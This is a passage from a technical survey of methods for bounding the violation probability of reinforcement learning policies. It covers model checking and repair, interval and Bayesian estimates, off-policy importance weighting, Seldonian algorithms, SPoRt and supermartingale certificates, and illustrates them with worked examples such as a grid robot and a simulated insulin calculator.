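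Pathak and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to cross a square grid without entering "fatal" cells. The robot had learned its strategy through reinforcement learning, and the target was a violation probability of at most 0.1%. On the 48 × 48 grid, 77 repair steps reduced the risk from 15.9% to 0.1%. The table shows how the repair scaled, with a time limit of 45 minutes per run.

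| Grid | States | Repairs between model checks | Risk before | Risk after | Time spent on model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 2,305 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 0.8 seconds |
| 256 × 256 | 65,537 | 1 | 13.0% | 0.0% | 129 seconds |
| 512 × 512 | 262,145 | 1 | 16.8% | 10.1% | Timeout |
| 512 × 512 | 262,145 | 20 | 16.8% | 0% | 145 seconds |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1,048,577 | 1 | 10.5% | 10.4% | Timeout |
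| 1024 × 1024 | 1,048,577 | 100 | 10.5% | 3.6% | 378 seconds |

The repairs took a few thousandths of a second, and model checking used most of the time. Running the model checker less often let the algorithm succeed on the 512 × 512 grid, but it overshot the target because it kept making repairs between checks after the policy had already met it. On the largest grid, which had a million states, the algorithm finished in time but left the risk at 36 times the target. The greedy method can still repair far larger models than the formula-based one.

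The table also doesn't show how well the robots still did their task after repair. *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics*, by the same group (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella), acknowledges that greedy repair can account for rewards only in a limited, heuristic way. It describes a household robot that learns a task at the factory and then adapts to its owner. If the factory check fails, the engineers change the reward and train the robot again. If the check fails after the robot adapts to its owner, the software repairs the policy, checks it again, and resets the robot if the repair didn't work. *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015) tried out this factory-to-home scenario because the group's earlier test cases had been "relatively simple and confined".

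### Sampling error in the learned model

A model checker's result is exact for the chain it is given, but that chain is estimated from finite data. Suppose the 5% chance of a fall from B was estimated from 20 falls in 400 visits. With an error allowance of 2.5%, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on that chance is about 7.6%. Putting $f = 0.076$ into the formula gives a violation probability of about 1.9%, instead of 1.23%. The 1.23% figure is only a best guess, and the true risk is about as likely to be above it as below.

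The 20% chance of moving from A to B must also be estimated. If the estimate comes from 400 such moves in 2,000 visits to A, its upper limit is about 21.8%, again with an error allowance of 2.5%. The two upper limits together give a violation probability of at most about 2.1%, with a total error allowance of 5%.

The same data can be used to bound the risk by counting failures directly. Of the 400 visits to B, 380 led back to A, so the 2,000 visits to A came from 1,620 separate episodes, 20 of which ended in the fatal state. With the same 5% allowance, the Clopper–Pearson bound on whole episodes is about 1.8%. The model-based bound is slightly worse because it allows for bad luck in both estimates at once. Building a model can therefore reduce precision when all the data comes from whole episodes of the finished policy.

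A model can give a much tighter bound than testing whole episodes when an accident requires several unlikely events. Suppose an accident needs three faults in a row, each with a probability of one in 20, so the probability of a violation is one in 8,000. If a simulator can start from any state, an engineer can test each stage 400 times. With 20 faults at each stage, the upper limit on each fault's probability is just under 8%, even after splitting a 5% error allowance three ways. Multiplying the three limits gives a bound of about 0.05%, whereas running 1,200 whole episodes would give a bound of 0.25% at best. But multiplying the limits only works if the model has the right structure. If the first fault makes the second more likely and the states don't record that the first has happened, the product is wrong.

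#### Why repair makes the problem worse

Repair moves probability towards actions that look safe, and an action can look safe because the agent has hardly tried it. Suppose the log contains only 20 careful steps at B, with no falls. If the true chance of a fall is 1%, there is an 82% chance of seeing no falls in 20 steps. The estimated chance of a fall is zero, so a repair algorithm could switch almost entirely to careful steps and report a violation probability close to zero. But 20 steps without a fall only support an upper limit of 13.9% on the chance of a fall, with a 5% error allowance. If the chance were that high, the repaired policy's risk from A would be 3.4%, nearly three times the risk before the repair.

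Testing the repaired policy on new episodes avoids this problem, but the policy then needs a safety margin. The repaired four-state policy has a true risk of 0.4975%, so with a tolerance of 0.5% it would pass a zero-failure test at 95% confidence only 5% of the time. If the policy must pass such a test, it is therefore better to aim for a risk well below the tolerance than to change the policy as little as possible.

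#### Solving for the worst case

Another way to answer the objection is to keep the uncertainty in the model. An interval model gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number, and a solver looks for the highest violation probability that any values within those ranges could produce.

For each state, the solver starts by giving every successor the lowest probability in its range. It then hands out the remaining probability to the riskiest successor first, up to the top of that successor's range, then to the next riskiest, until the probabilities add up to 1. At B, the range for a fall is 3.1% to 7.6% and the range for a return to A is 92.4% to 96.9%. The lowest values add up to 95.5%, so the remaining 4.5 points all go to the fall. The solver recalculates every state's risk with these probabilities and repeats the process until the risks stop changing.

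PAC statistical model checking turns this into a guarantee with a stated error allowance, $\delta$. The engineer splits $\delta$ among all the estimated probabilities, so that the ranges are all correct at once with confidence $1-\delta$. The chain for the 48 × 48 grid has 17,859 transitions, and dividing 5% among them leaves an allowance of about three in a million each. For a move that never appears in the data, getting the same upper limit on its probability then takes only about 4.3 times as many visits as it would with the full 5%.

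If the ranges cover every action in every state, the guarantee holds for all policies at once. An engineer can then repair the policy, or compare a thousand alternatives and choose the best, without the corrections that direct testing requires when choosing among saved versions. The scarce data on careful steps would also no longer mislead the engineer, because the range for those steps would extend to 13.9% or more and the solver would penalize them for it.

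After 50 visits to B, there is a 7.7% chance of having seen no fall, in which case the estimated chain contains no route to the fatal state and its computed risk is zero. A worst-case solver must therefore allow for moves that never occurred in the data, for example by assigning a fall a probability of up to 5.8% after 50 visits without one. Ruling out such a move entirely requires a known minimum transition probability, $p_{min}$, as well as enough visits.

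Robust anytime learning uses interval models while data is still arriving. The intervals start wide and shrink as the agent gains experience, and at any point the agent can use the policy with the best worst-case result so far.

The weakness of all these methods is that small errors add up. If the probabilities in each state could be wrong by a total of 0.1 percentage points, the true and estimated chains have up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of moving to different states at each step. After 100 steps, their violation probabilities can differ by almost 10 percentage points. A worst-case solver assumes that every error understates the risk, although real errors partly cancel out. Its bound is valid but may be far too high to be useful unless the data include a very large number of visits to each important state.

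#### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible value before any data arrives, and updates it with each observation. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* applies this to transition probabilities that a robot learns from its operational data, both before and during a mission. One of its two estimators uses a set of priors, so that the answer doesn't depend on a single one. For example, one prior might count as ten imaginary falls from B and another as ten imaginary safe returns. After 20 falls in 400 real visits, they give estimates of $30/410 = 7.3\%$ and $20/410 = 4.9\%$. After 200 falls in 4,000 visits, the estimates are 5.2% and 5.0%, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

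Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, keep errors from accumulating by applying Bayesian updates to whole episodes. If $s$ episodes were safe and $v$ were not, a uniform prior gives a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $v+1$ for the chance that an episode is safe. The confidence is the share of this distribution that meets the requirement. For a tolerance of 0.1%, it reaches 95% after 2,994 safe episodes with no unsafe ones, one fewer than the zero-failure formula requires. During training, the agent concentrates on reward while the confidence is high and on avoiding violations while it is low.

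This is a form of testing and needs no model of the transitions. Its confidence also means something different from $1-\delta$. It is correct on average over many policies whose violation probabilities are distributed as the prior assumes. A uniform prior spreads these probabilities evenly from 0 to 100%, but training that relaxes as soon as the requirement seems satisfied is likely to produce policies close to the limit. The procedure also checks the confidence after every episode, which gives a policy just above the limit repeated chances to pass.

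The uniform prior also causes a problem when the tolerance is strict. The procedure rejects a policy once the estimated probability that the policy is too risky is high enough, but before any testing the uniform prior already puts 99.9% of its weight on violation probabilities above 0.1%. With a tolerance of 0.1% and a required confidence of 95%, the procedure as published would reject every policy after one episode, even if that episode was safe. Requiring a minimum number of episodes or using a more suitable prior would solve this.

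### Neural policies and state spaces too large to list

A model checker needs a list of states, but a robot's position and speed can take any value in a range. Rounding these values makes the list finite, but its length grows exponentially with the number of variables. CartPole has only four variables, and dividing each into 1,000 values produces $10^{12}$ states. Even when the list fits in memory, there can be too little data. Visiting each state of the 1024 × 1024 grid 400 times would take over 400 million steps, and an ordinary training run would spend most of its steps in the same few regions. Counting failures avoids both the memory problem and the need to visit every state many times.

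Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle neural policies by grouping states into regions instead of rounding them off. They assume the equations of motion are known, so they don't use a training log. The randomness comes from faults, such as a motor that sometimes fails to carry out the network's command.

*Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) describes the method in detail. The method computes upper and lower limits on the network's outputs over a whole region. If these limits show that the network picks the same action everywhere in the region, the region can serve as a single abstract state. If not, the algorithm splits the region and repeats the check on each part. It then calculates which regions the agent could reach next, with and without a fault. Because the agent's exact position inside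 a region is unknown, the model checker uses the most dangerous one. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability for every starting state in the region, and further splitting tightens it.

Bacci compared the method with listing every state to three decimal places. The comparison stops at six time steps because listing the states for longer horizons took more than five hours. For CartPole, the method computed a maximum failure probability close to zero for large parts of the set of starting states. These bounds need no allowance for sampling error because the method doesn't sample. They are loose because it groups states together. More computing time can tighten them, but it can't correct errors in the equations of motion.

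When a policy chooses actions at random, the probability of an action may vary within a region, for instance from 60% to 80%. Bacci therefore uses interval models here too, with ranges that come from grouping states rather than from limited data. Narrower ranges describe the policy more accurately, but the number of regions grows exponentially as the permitted width shrinks.

Modelling only a random policy's most probable action in each state is a shortcut that can underestimate risk. The repaired four-state policy steps carefully seven times out of eight, so this shortcut would leave out the hurried steps and give a risk of 0.25%, half the true figure. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use the shortcut as a baseline for their method, which combines a given MDP with a trained policy and passes the result to the model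 checker Storm.

Repairing a neural policy is harder than repairing a table, because changing the network's weights affects its behaviour in many states at once. The proof that a greedy repair never raises the risk elsewhere relies on changing the policy only in selected states. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose alternating between verification and repair. A verification tool finds counterexamples, which are starting states from which the policy becomes unsafe. An optimiser adjusts the weights until the policy is safe from all of them, and the tool searches again. Simulating every episode during the optimisation would be slow, so a second network, the safety critic, predicts how close the agent will come to danger. The critic can be wrong, so the procedure also retrains it on the new counterexamples.

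If the procedure ends and the verification tool misses no counterexamples, the policy is safe from every starting state. But the procedure may never end, and Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work. Their environments are deterministic, so the method aims for no violations and doesn't handle a tolerance such as 1%. An engineer can inspect and change the decision trees in VESPA more easily than a network's weights. In the conference tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) say the reason to use formal methods is that their proofs give strict guarantees. When a policy is checked against a learned model, such a proof covers the real environment only if the model's ranges contain the true probabilities.

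## Bounding a new policy from an old policy's data

Sometimes even a test run of a new policy is too dangerous. If the policy sets insulin doses, one bad dose can put a patient in a coma. The evidence for a bound on the new policy's risk then has to come from records of a baseline policy, such as the dosing rule the patient already follows.

The methods below work without a model of how the environment responds to each action. They require knowing how much more or less often the new policy would take an action than the baseline did, which an engineer who has both policies can calculate exactly.

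### Reweighting the old episodes

Let $V(\tau)$ be 1 if an episode $\tau$ breaks the safety requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of any particular episode is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, of each action the policy takes and of each response from the environment. Dividing an episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the baseline cancels the starting state and the responses, because they are the same for both policies. The result is the episode's importance weight:

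$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Multiplying each old episode by its weight turns an average over the baseline's episodes into an average over the new policy's:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[w(\tau)\,V(\tau)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,V(\tau_i).$$

Suppose a delivery robot decides twice per episode whether to drive fast or slowly. The baseline chooses fast 50% of the time, and the new policy would choose it 80% of the time. Each fast choice multiplies the episode's weight by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and each slow choice multiplies it by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The table shows these weights applied to 1,000 old episodes.

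| Choices | Old episodes | Crashes | Weight | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast both times | 250 | 10 | 2.56 | 25.6 |
| Fast once, slow once | 500 | 4 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Slow both times | 250 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14 | | 28.16 |

The baseline crashed in 1.4% of episodes. The new policy has never controlled the robot, but its estimated crash rate is 2.8%.

This works only if the baseline sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. If the baseline had never driven fast, the records would contain no evidence about fast driving, and computing the weight would require dividing by zero.

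The engineer also needs the baseline's action probabilities, and can estimate them from the records if they are missing. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that estimated probabilities often give a more accurate result than the true ones, because they correct for actions that the baseline happened to choose more often than expected.

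The records must also show each decision as the agent made it. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) point out in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* that medical studies typically group patient data into fixed time intervals, and that researchers understand little about how this affects safety. If a patient receives two doses within one interval, the grouped record may show a single action, and the weight is then calculated for a decision that nobody made.

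### Long episodes and extreme weights

The weights multiply at every step, so they spread out quickly as episodes get longer. If the robot makes the same kind of choice at each of $T$ steps, the average weight is always 1, but the variance is $1.36^T - 1$, which is 0.85 for two steps, about 21 for ten and nearly five million for 50.

At 50 steps, more than half of the old episodes have a weight below 0.00002, while an episode in which the robot drove fast at every step would have a weight of 16 billion. The weights average 1 only because of episodes so rare that an ordinary set of records contains none of them. The estimated violation probability will therefore usually be far too low, even though the estimator is unbiased (correct on average over many sets of records).

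If a very safe baseline's records contain no violations, the estimated risk is zero for every new policy, including an unsafe one.

### Turning the estimate into a bound

In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which uses only old data to put a confidence limit on a new policy's performance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes their bounds as based on concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. Thomas and his colleagues adapted these inequalities to the high variance and wide range of importance-weighted results.

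*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses a standard inequality of this kind, the empirical Bernstein inequality, for problems with one decision per episode. If $\hat p$ is the weighted estimate, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the weighted results and $b$ is the largest possible weight, then with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$p_{\text{new}} \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

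For the two-step robot, the 95% upper bound is 7.2%. If the new policy itself had crashed in 28 of 1,000 episodes, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 3.8%, so relying on old data roughly doubles the bound. With ten steps, the largest weight is 110, and the last term alone would raise the bound to 95% even if none of the 1,000 old episodes contained a crash.

An engineer can reduce the range by capping large weights, but capping the weights of crashes would understate the risk. The safe way is to calculate a lower bound on the chance of a *safe* episode. Capping the weights of safe episodes can only lower the estimate, so the bound stays valid. However, in the ten-step example, with weights capped at 10, the bound can never exceed 73%, even if no episode has ever failed.

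Other methods reduce the variance in different ways:

- The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that this can greatly reduce the variance but introduces bias, so the bound above no longer applies directly.
- *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) leaves out states that don't affect the result. If only two of the robot's 50 decisions could lead to a crash, the weight would have two factors instead of 50. But someone must know which decisions those are, and leaving out one that matters makes the estimate wrong.
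- *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines learned models with bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. The resulting confidence limits are only approximate.
- *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) replaces the weights with a set of value functions that are consistent with the data, and takes the worst value in the set. To make the calculation practical, it searches only a restricted family of smooth functions, so the guarantee depends on the true value function belonging to that family.

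### Seldonian algorithms

An engineer usually wants to find a good new policy, not just evaluate an existing one. Searching for the policy with the lowest estimated risk favours policies that look safe in the old data by luck, just as choosing among saved versions does.

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by splitting the data. Its algorithm uses one part to choose a single candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the later test. It then calculates a confidence bound for that candidate from the other part, which had no influence on the choice. If the bound meets the requirement, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the baseline stays in use.

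They call algorithms with such a guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\left(g(\text{returned policy}) \le 0\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The randomness comes from the data, and a run that ends without a solution counts as acceptable. The user doesn't need to know which policies are dangerous. UMass' *AI Safety* explains that labelling the past records that contain undesirable behaviour is enough. The page also argues that an algorithm that had to be certain could never act.

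When data is scarce, the guarantee can be weaker than it appears, because $\delta$ limits the share of all runs that return an unacceptable policy, not the share of returned policies that are unacceptable. If $\delta$ is 5% and the algorithm finds a solution for only one data set in ten, up to half of the policies it returns could be unacceptable without breaking the guarantee. A second run on the same test data requires splitting the error allowance, as with repeated tests of saved versions.

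#### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a bolus calculator, which tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. They used a detailed simulator of human metabolism, treated each day of treatment as an episode, and required high confidence that a new policy would not increase a measure of low blood sugar.

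One experiment compared the Seldonian algorithm with a similar one that used importance weighting to choose the policy with the best predicted performance, but had no safety test. Over 200 trials, the algorithm without the test often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

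If 200 independent trials produce no harmful policy, the 95% upper bound on the chance of producing one is about 1.5%. This is good evidence that the test worked in the simulator. However, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier preprint of the work, calls the diabetes algorithm "quasi-Seldonian", Thomas and colleagues' term for algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as treating an average of limited data as normally distributed. Such an algorithm can work well in practice but has no strict guarantee.

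A later tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, gives more detail on how much data the method needs. It uses an open-source approximation of the simulator and a single virtual patient. The policy calculates each injection as

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrates in the meal}}{CR} + \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{CF},$$

where $CR$ and $CF$ are numbers that a doctor adjusts for each person. The doctor proposes a range for each one. Every morning the baseline picks values at random from these ranges, and the algorithm looks for a smaller range that works better.

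The new range is a square fixed at a third of the original area, so the ordinary importance weight is 3 for a day whose values fall inside the square and 0 for any other day. When the developers let the algorithm choose the size as well, it shrank the square until only a few of the recorded days fell inside, clearly favoring days with lucky results.

In 100 trials with $\delta = 5\%$, the algorithm began to return solutions at about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to return one every time. It never returned a range that broke the safety constraint. The version without the constraint sometimes did, even with as much as 100 days of data.

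This is an easy case for importance weighting because the agent makes only one decision per day. If it chose new values before each of three meals and had the same freedom to narrow the range, the largest weight would be $3^3 = 27$. The constraint also compares the new range with a fixed score for the baseline, which the developers calculated from 5,000 simulated days. A real doctor would have to estimate that score from the patient's records. The developers also chose this virtual patient because many of the others reached impossible blood sugar levels within hours at all reasonable settings.

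### Doing no worse than the baseline

The insulin constraint is relative, since it requires the new policy to cause no more low blood sugar than the old one. If the user counts each unsafe episode as 1 and each safe one as 0, the constraint becomes $p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{base}}$. Satisfying it doesn't show that either probability is below a given tolerance. If the baseline fails in 3% of episodes and the tolerance is 1%, a new policy that fails in 2% can pass the test and still exceed the tolerance.

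Counting the baseline's failures can supply the missing limit on $p_{\text{base}}$. If the baseline runs for 2,995 episodes without a failure, $p_{\text{base}}$ is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the comparison also shows with 95% confidence that $p_{\text{new}}$ is no higher than $p_{\text{base}}$, then $p_{\text{new}}$ is at most 0.1% with at least 90% confidence.

Safe policy improvement instead guarantees, with high probability, that the new policy will earn at least as much reward as the baseline, sometimes allowing a small shortfall. One way to do this is to copy the baseline wherever the data are too sparse to support a change. Thomas and colleagues class work by Laroche, Trichelair and des Combes (2019) as safe policy improvement, and describe such methods as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian algorithms that recognise only one kind of undesirable behaviour, a drop in the main objective.

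A policy can improve on that measure while becoming more dangerous, as in the four-state chain when the agent switches from the detour to the short route. A safe policy improvement method would allow that switch. The guarantee is still useful when the reward measures safety and people already accept the baseline's risk, as they may with an established medical treatment.

### SPoRt: limiting the change in advance

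The method SPoRt, by Cloete and colleagues, gives an absolute bound without weighting individual episodes. The engineer first counts the baseline's failures to get an upper bound $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ on its violation probability. The new policy must then satisfy

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{task}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)} \le \alpha \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

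where $\pi_{\text{task}}$ is the new policy and $\alpha$ is a number slightly above 1. Each step can make an episode at most $\alpha$ times as likely as before, so no episode of $T$ steps can have an importance weight above $\alpha^T$. Adding up the probabilities of all unsafe episodes gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{task}} = \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T.$$

The only statistical uncertainty is in $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$. If that bound is true, the new bound holds for every policy within the limit at once, so the engineer can choose any of them, as with interval models. The new bound is also available before training begins, so it can cover the policies that the agent uses while it learns.

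With $\varepsilon_{\text{base}} = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.05$, the bound is 1.1% for 50 steps and 13% for 100 steps. Beyond 141 steps it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Yet $\alpha = 1.05$ allows very little change. An action that the baseline takes half the time can become at most 52.5% likely, and the new policy can shift less than 5% of the total probability in any state.

SPoRt enforces the limit by adjusting the policy that the engineer would like to use. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem, which takes milliseconds, to find the permitted action probabilities closest to that policy's. The method assumes that actions follow a normal distribution. The permitted distribution must be narrower than the baseline's, because a wider one would make extreme actions far more than $\alpha$ times as likely. When the action is a single number and $\alpha = 1.05$, the mean can move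 by only about 5% of the baseline's standard deviation. A more random baseline therefore leaves more room for improvement, and a deterministic one leaves none.

#### How the bound compares with the failures

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a hazard. From about 10,000 baseline episodes, they calculated $\varepsilon_{\text{base}} = 0.9\%$ with an error allowance of one in ten million. They then trained the robot to reach the goal faster with Projected PPO, a version of PPO that keeps the agent within the limit on how far the new policy can depart from the baseline. The table compares the bound from the formula with an upper bound based on failures in 1,000 test episodes of the new policy.

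| $\alpha$ | Bound before testing | Bound from 1,000 test episodes | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the baseline) | 0.9% | about 2.5% | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | about 10% | about 2.5% | 13.7 |
| 100 | above 100% | about 2.5% | 12.0 |

The test bound for the baseline is higher than 0.9% because it comes from a tenth as many episodes. The test bound barely changes as $\alpha$ rises, while the advance bound reaches 100% at about $\alpha = 1.25$. Most of the speed gain came from policies for which the advance bound was useless, although testing suggests that these policies were no more dangerous than the baseline.

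Cloete and colleagues also applied the limit to a policy after training it only for speed, so that it drove straight at the goal. At $\alpha = 100$ this policy reached the goal in 11.3 steps on average, but its average path crossed the hazard and its violation rate was much higher than that of the policy trained under the limit. A large $\alpha$ therefore permits both safe and dangerous policies, and the advance bound has to cover the dangerous ones.

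### When the horizon is long

The main objection to these methods is that their bounds become useless over long horizons. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge this and say that SPoRt suits tasks with short episodes. They explain that the bound multiplies every action's probability by $\alpha$, so the probabilities add up to more than 1, and the excess compounds at each step.

A better proof can't tighten the bound without more information about the task. Suppose a failure happens only if the agent makes the same choice at all 50 steps, and the baseline makes that choice 87.1% of the time. The baseline's violation probability is then $0.871^{50}$, or 0.1%. A policy with $\alpha = 1.05$ can make the choice 91.5% of the time, which raises the violation probability to 1.1%, exactly the value the formula gives. If a failure depended on only one choice per episode, the same change could raise the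 risk to at most 0.105%. The formula has to cover the worse case because it doesn't account for how failures happen.

Cloete and colleagues reduced $T$ in their experiment by having the robot make decisions a tenth as often and by cutting the maximum episode length from 100 steps to 21, since the trained baseline needed only about 14 on average. A robot that decides less often reacts more slowly, and a shorter time limit turns some late arrivals into failures. $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ includes both effects, so the bound remains valid. Choosing the best of 100 possible lengths from the same data would normally require a correction, but with their error allowance the total across all 100 would still be only one in 100,000. Neither change helps a robot that must stay safe for a full working day and react within a fraction of a second.

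The theorem also allows a different limit $\alpha_t$ at each step, and the bound is then $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ times the product of the limits. If $\varepsilon_{\text{base}}$ is 0.1% and a new policy copies the baseline except at ten chosen steps, each with a limit of 1.05, the bound is 0.16% however long the episode lasts. This suits tasks where most of the possible improvement is at a few known steps.

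An engineer can also change the policy in stages, running each new policy within its advance bound, counting its failures and then using it as the next baseline. With 50 steps and a tolerance of 1%, a baseline bound of 0.1% allows $\alpha$ to be about 1.047. If the new policy completes 2,995 episodes without a failure, its bound drops to 0.1% and the engineer can make another change of the same size. Doubling the probability of one action would take 16 rounds, or about 48,000 episodes without a failure, and more if the engineer splits the error allowance among the rounds.

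## Proving a bound with a certificate

SPoRt's bound becomes useless over long horizons because its formula contains no information about how failures happen. A certificate includes that information, so it can bound the risk of an episode of any length. It also covers every state in its scope, so it accounts for failures as rare as those in the VESPA experiment, which an ordinary test would miss. To write a certificate, an engineer needs a description of how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

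### Checking one decision at a time

The simplest proofs about a neural policy concern a single decision and need no model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that can drive forward, turn left or turn right, and has an obstacle directly ahead. The engineer specifies a region of inputs, such as all sensor readings within a set error of those the obstacle should produce. The check must show that the policy never gives driving forward the highest score for any input in this region.

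Bound propagation starts from the range of each input and calculates the range of values that each layer of the network can produce, ending with a range for every score. Suppose a tiny network reads one sensor value $x$ between 0 and 1, and scores driving forward at $x$ and turning left at $x + 0.6$. Left always scores higher, but bound propagation can't prove it from the full input range, because forward's range of 0 to 1 overlaps left's range of 0.6 to 1.6. Splitting the input range at 0.5 gives a proof, since forward scores at most 0.5 and left at least 0.6 in the lower half, while forward scores at most 1 and left at least 1.1 in the upper half. More precise tools also track how each score depends on the input, and would prove this example without a split.

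In satisfiability solving, the engineer writes the network and the forbidden choice as a set of constraints, and a solver searches the region for an input that satisfies them all. If it finds one, the engineer has a specific failure to study. If it proves that none exists, the decision is safe throughout the region.

The search can take an extremely long time. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The problem is easy once the solver has fixed which neurons output zero, but 50 neurons allow about $10^{15}$ combinations. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and others that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Bound propagation with repeated splitting has the same worst case. On the survey's reinforcement-learning benchmarks, it nevertheless scaled better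 than exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

Finding every unsafe input is even harder. For one aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region. An approximate method covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. An engineer can use such a map to decide where the agent needs more training.

None of these results bounds the probability of a violation during an episode. Suppose a car's policy provably brakes whenever a wall is within 10 metres. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it can hit the wall even though every decision passes the check. The size of an unsafe region does not give a probability either. If the network chooses a forbidden action in 1% of a region, the agent may enter that 1% in every episode or in none.

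The check therefore has to include the environment. One approach calculates all the states the agent could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each calculation slightly overestimates the set, and these overestimates add up as the horizon gets longer.

### A function that bounds the risk

A certificate avoids following the agent through time. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain that it replaces a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on each state. When the environment involves chance, the usual certificate is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. It assigns a number $V(s)$ to every state such that:

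- $V(s) \ge 0$ in every state;
- $V(s) \ge 1$ in every unsafe state;
- in every other state, the expected value of $V$ after one step is at most $V(s)$:

$$\sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\,V(s') \le V(s).$$

These conditions imply a bound on the violation probability. Imagine that each episode stops as soon as the agent enters an unsafe state. By the last condition, the expected value of $V$ at any later step $t$ is at most its value at the start. That expected value is also at least the chance that the agent has entered an unsafe state by then, because every such episode contributes at least 1 to the average and no other episode contributes less than 0. Therefore

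$$\Pr(\text{unsafe by step } t) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V(s_t)] \;\le\; V(s_0).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so the bound holds with no limit on the number of steps. The same argument allowed a tester to check Wald's ratio $\Lambda$ after every episode.

In the four-state chain, let $V$ be 0.02 at A, 0.08 at B, 1 in the fatal state and 0 at the goal. The engineer has two inequalities to check:

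$$\text{A: } 0.2 \times 0.08 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.016 \le 0.02,$$

$$\text{B: } 0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.069 \le 0.08.$$

Both inequalities hold, so the violation probability from A is at most 2%. The lowest possible certificate is the true risk, $1/81$ (about 1.23%) at A and $5/81$ (about 6.17%) at B, which turns both inequalities into equalities. A guess below the true risk in any state must fail at least one check. For example, 1.2% at A and 6% at B pass the check at A but fail at B, where the expected next value is 6.14%.

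A loose certificate has the advantage of covering a range of environments. The one above proves the 2% bound as long as the chance of a fall from B is at most 6.1% and the chance of moving from A to B is at most 25%.

If the agent runs some risk at every step forever, a violation is eventually certain, and no valid certificate can have a starting value below 1. For a fixed horizon of $T$ steps, engineers can use a weaker condition that lets the expected value of $V$ rise by up to $c$ per step, which gives a bound of $V(s_0) + cT$. For an agent with an independent one-in-a-thousand risk at each step, setting $V$ to 0 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones gives $c = 0.001$. The bound is then 10% over 100 steps, close to the true risk of 9.5%, but it reaches 100% over 1,000 steps, where the true risk is 63%.

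Wang and colleagues mainly discuss barrier functions for deterministic systems, where a certificate identifies a set of states in which the agent can stay forever. Some of these certificates show only that safe actions exist, not that the trained policy chooses them, so they are better suited to a shield that corrects the policy at run time.

### Finding a certificate and checking it everywhere

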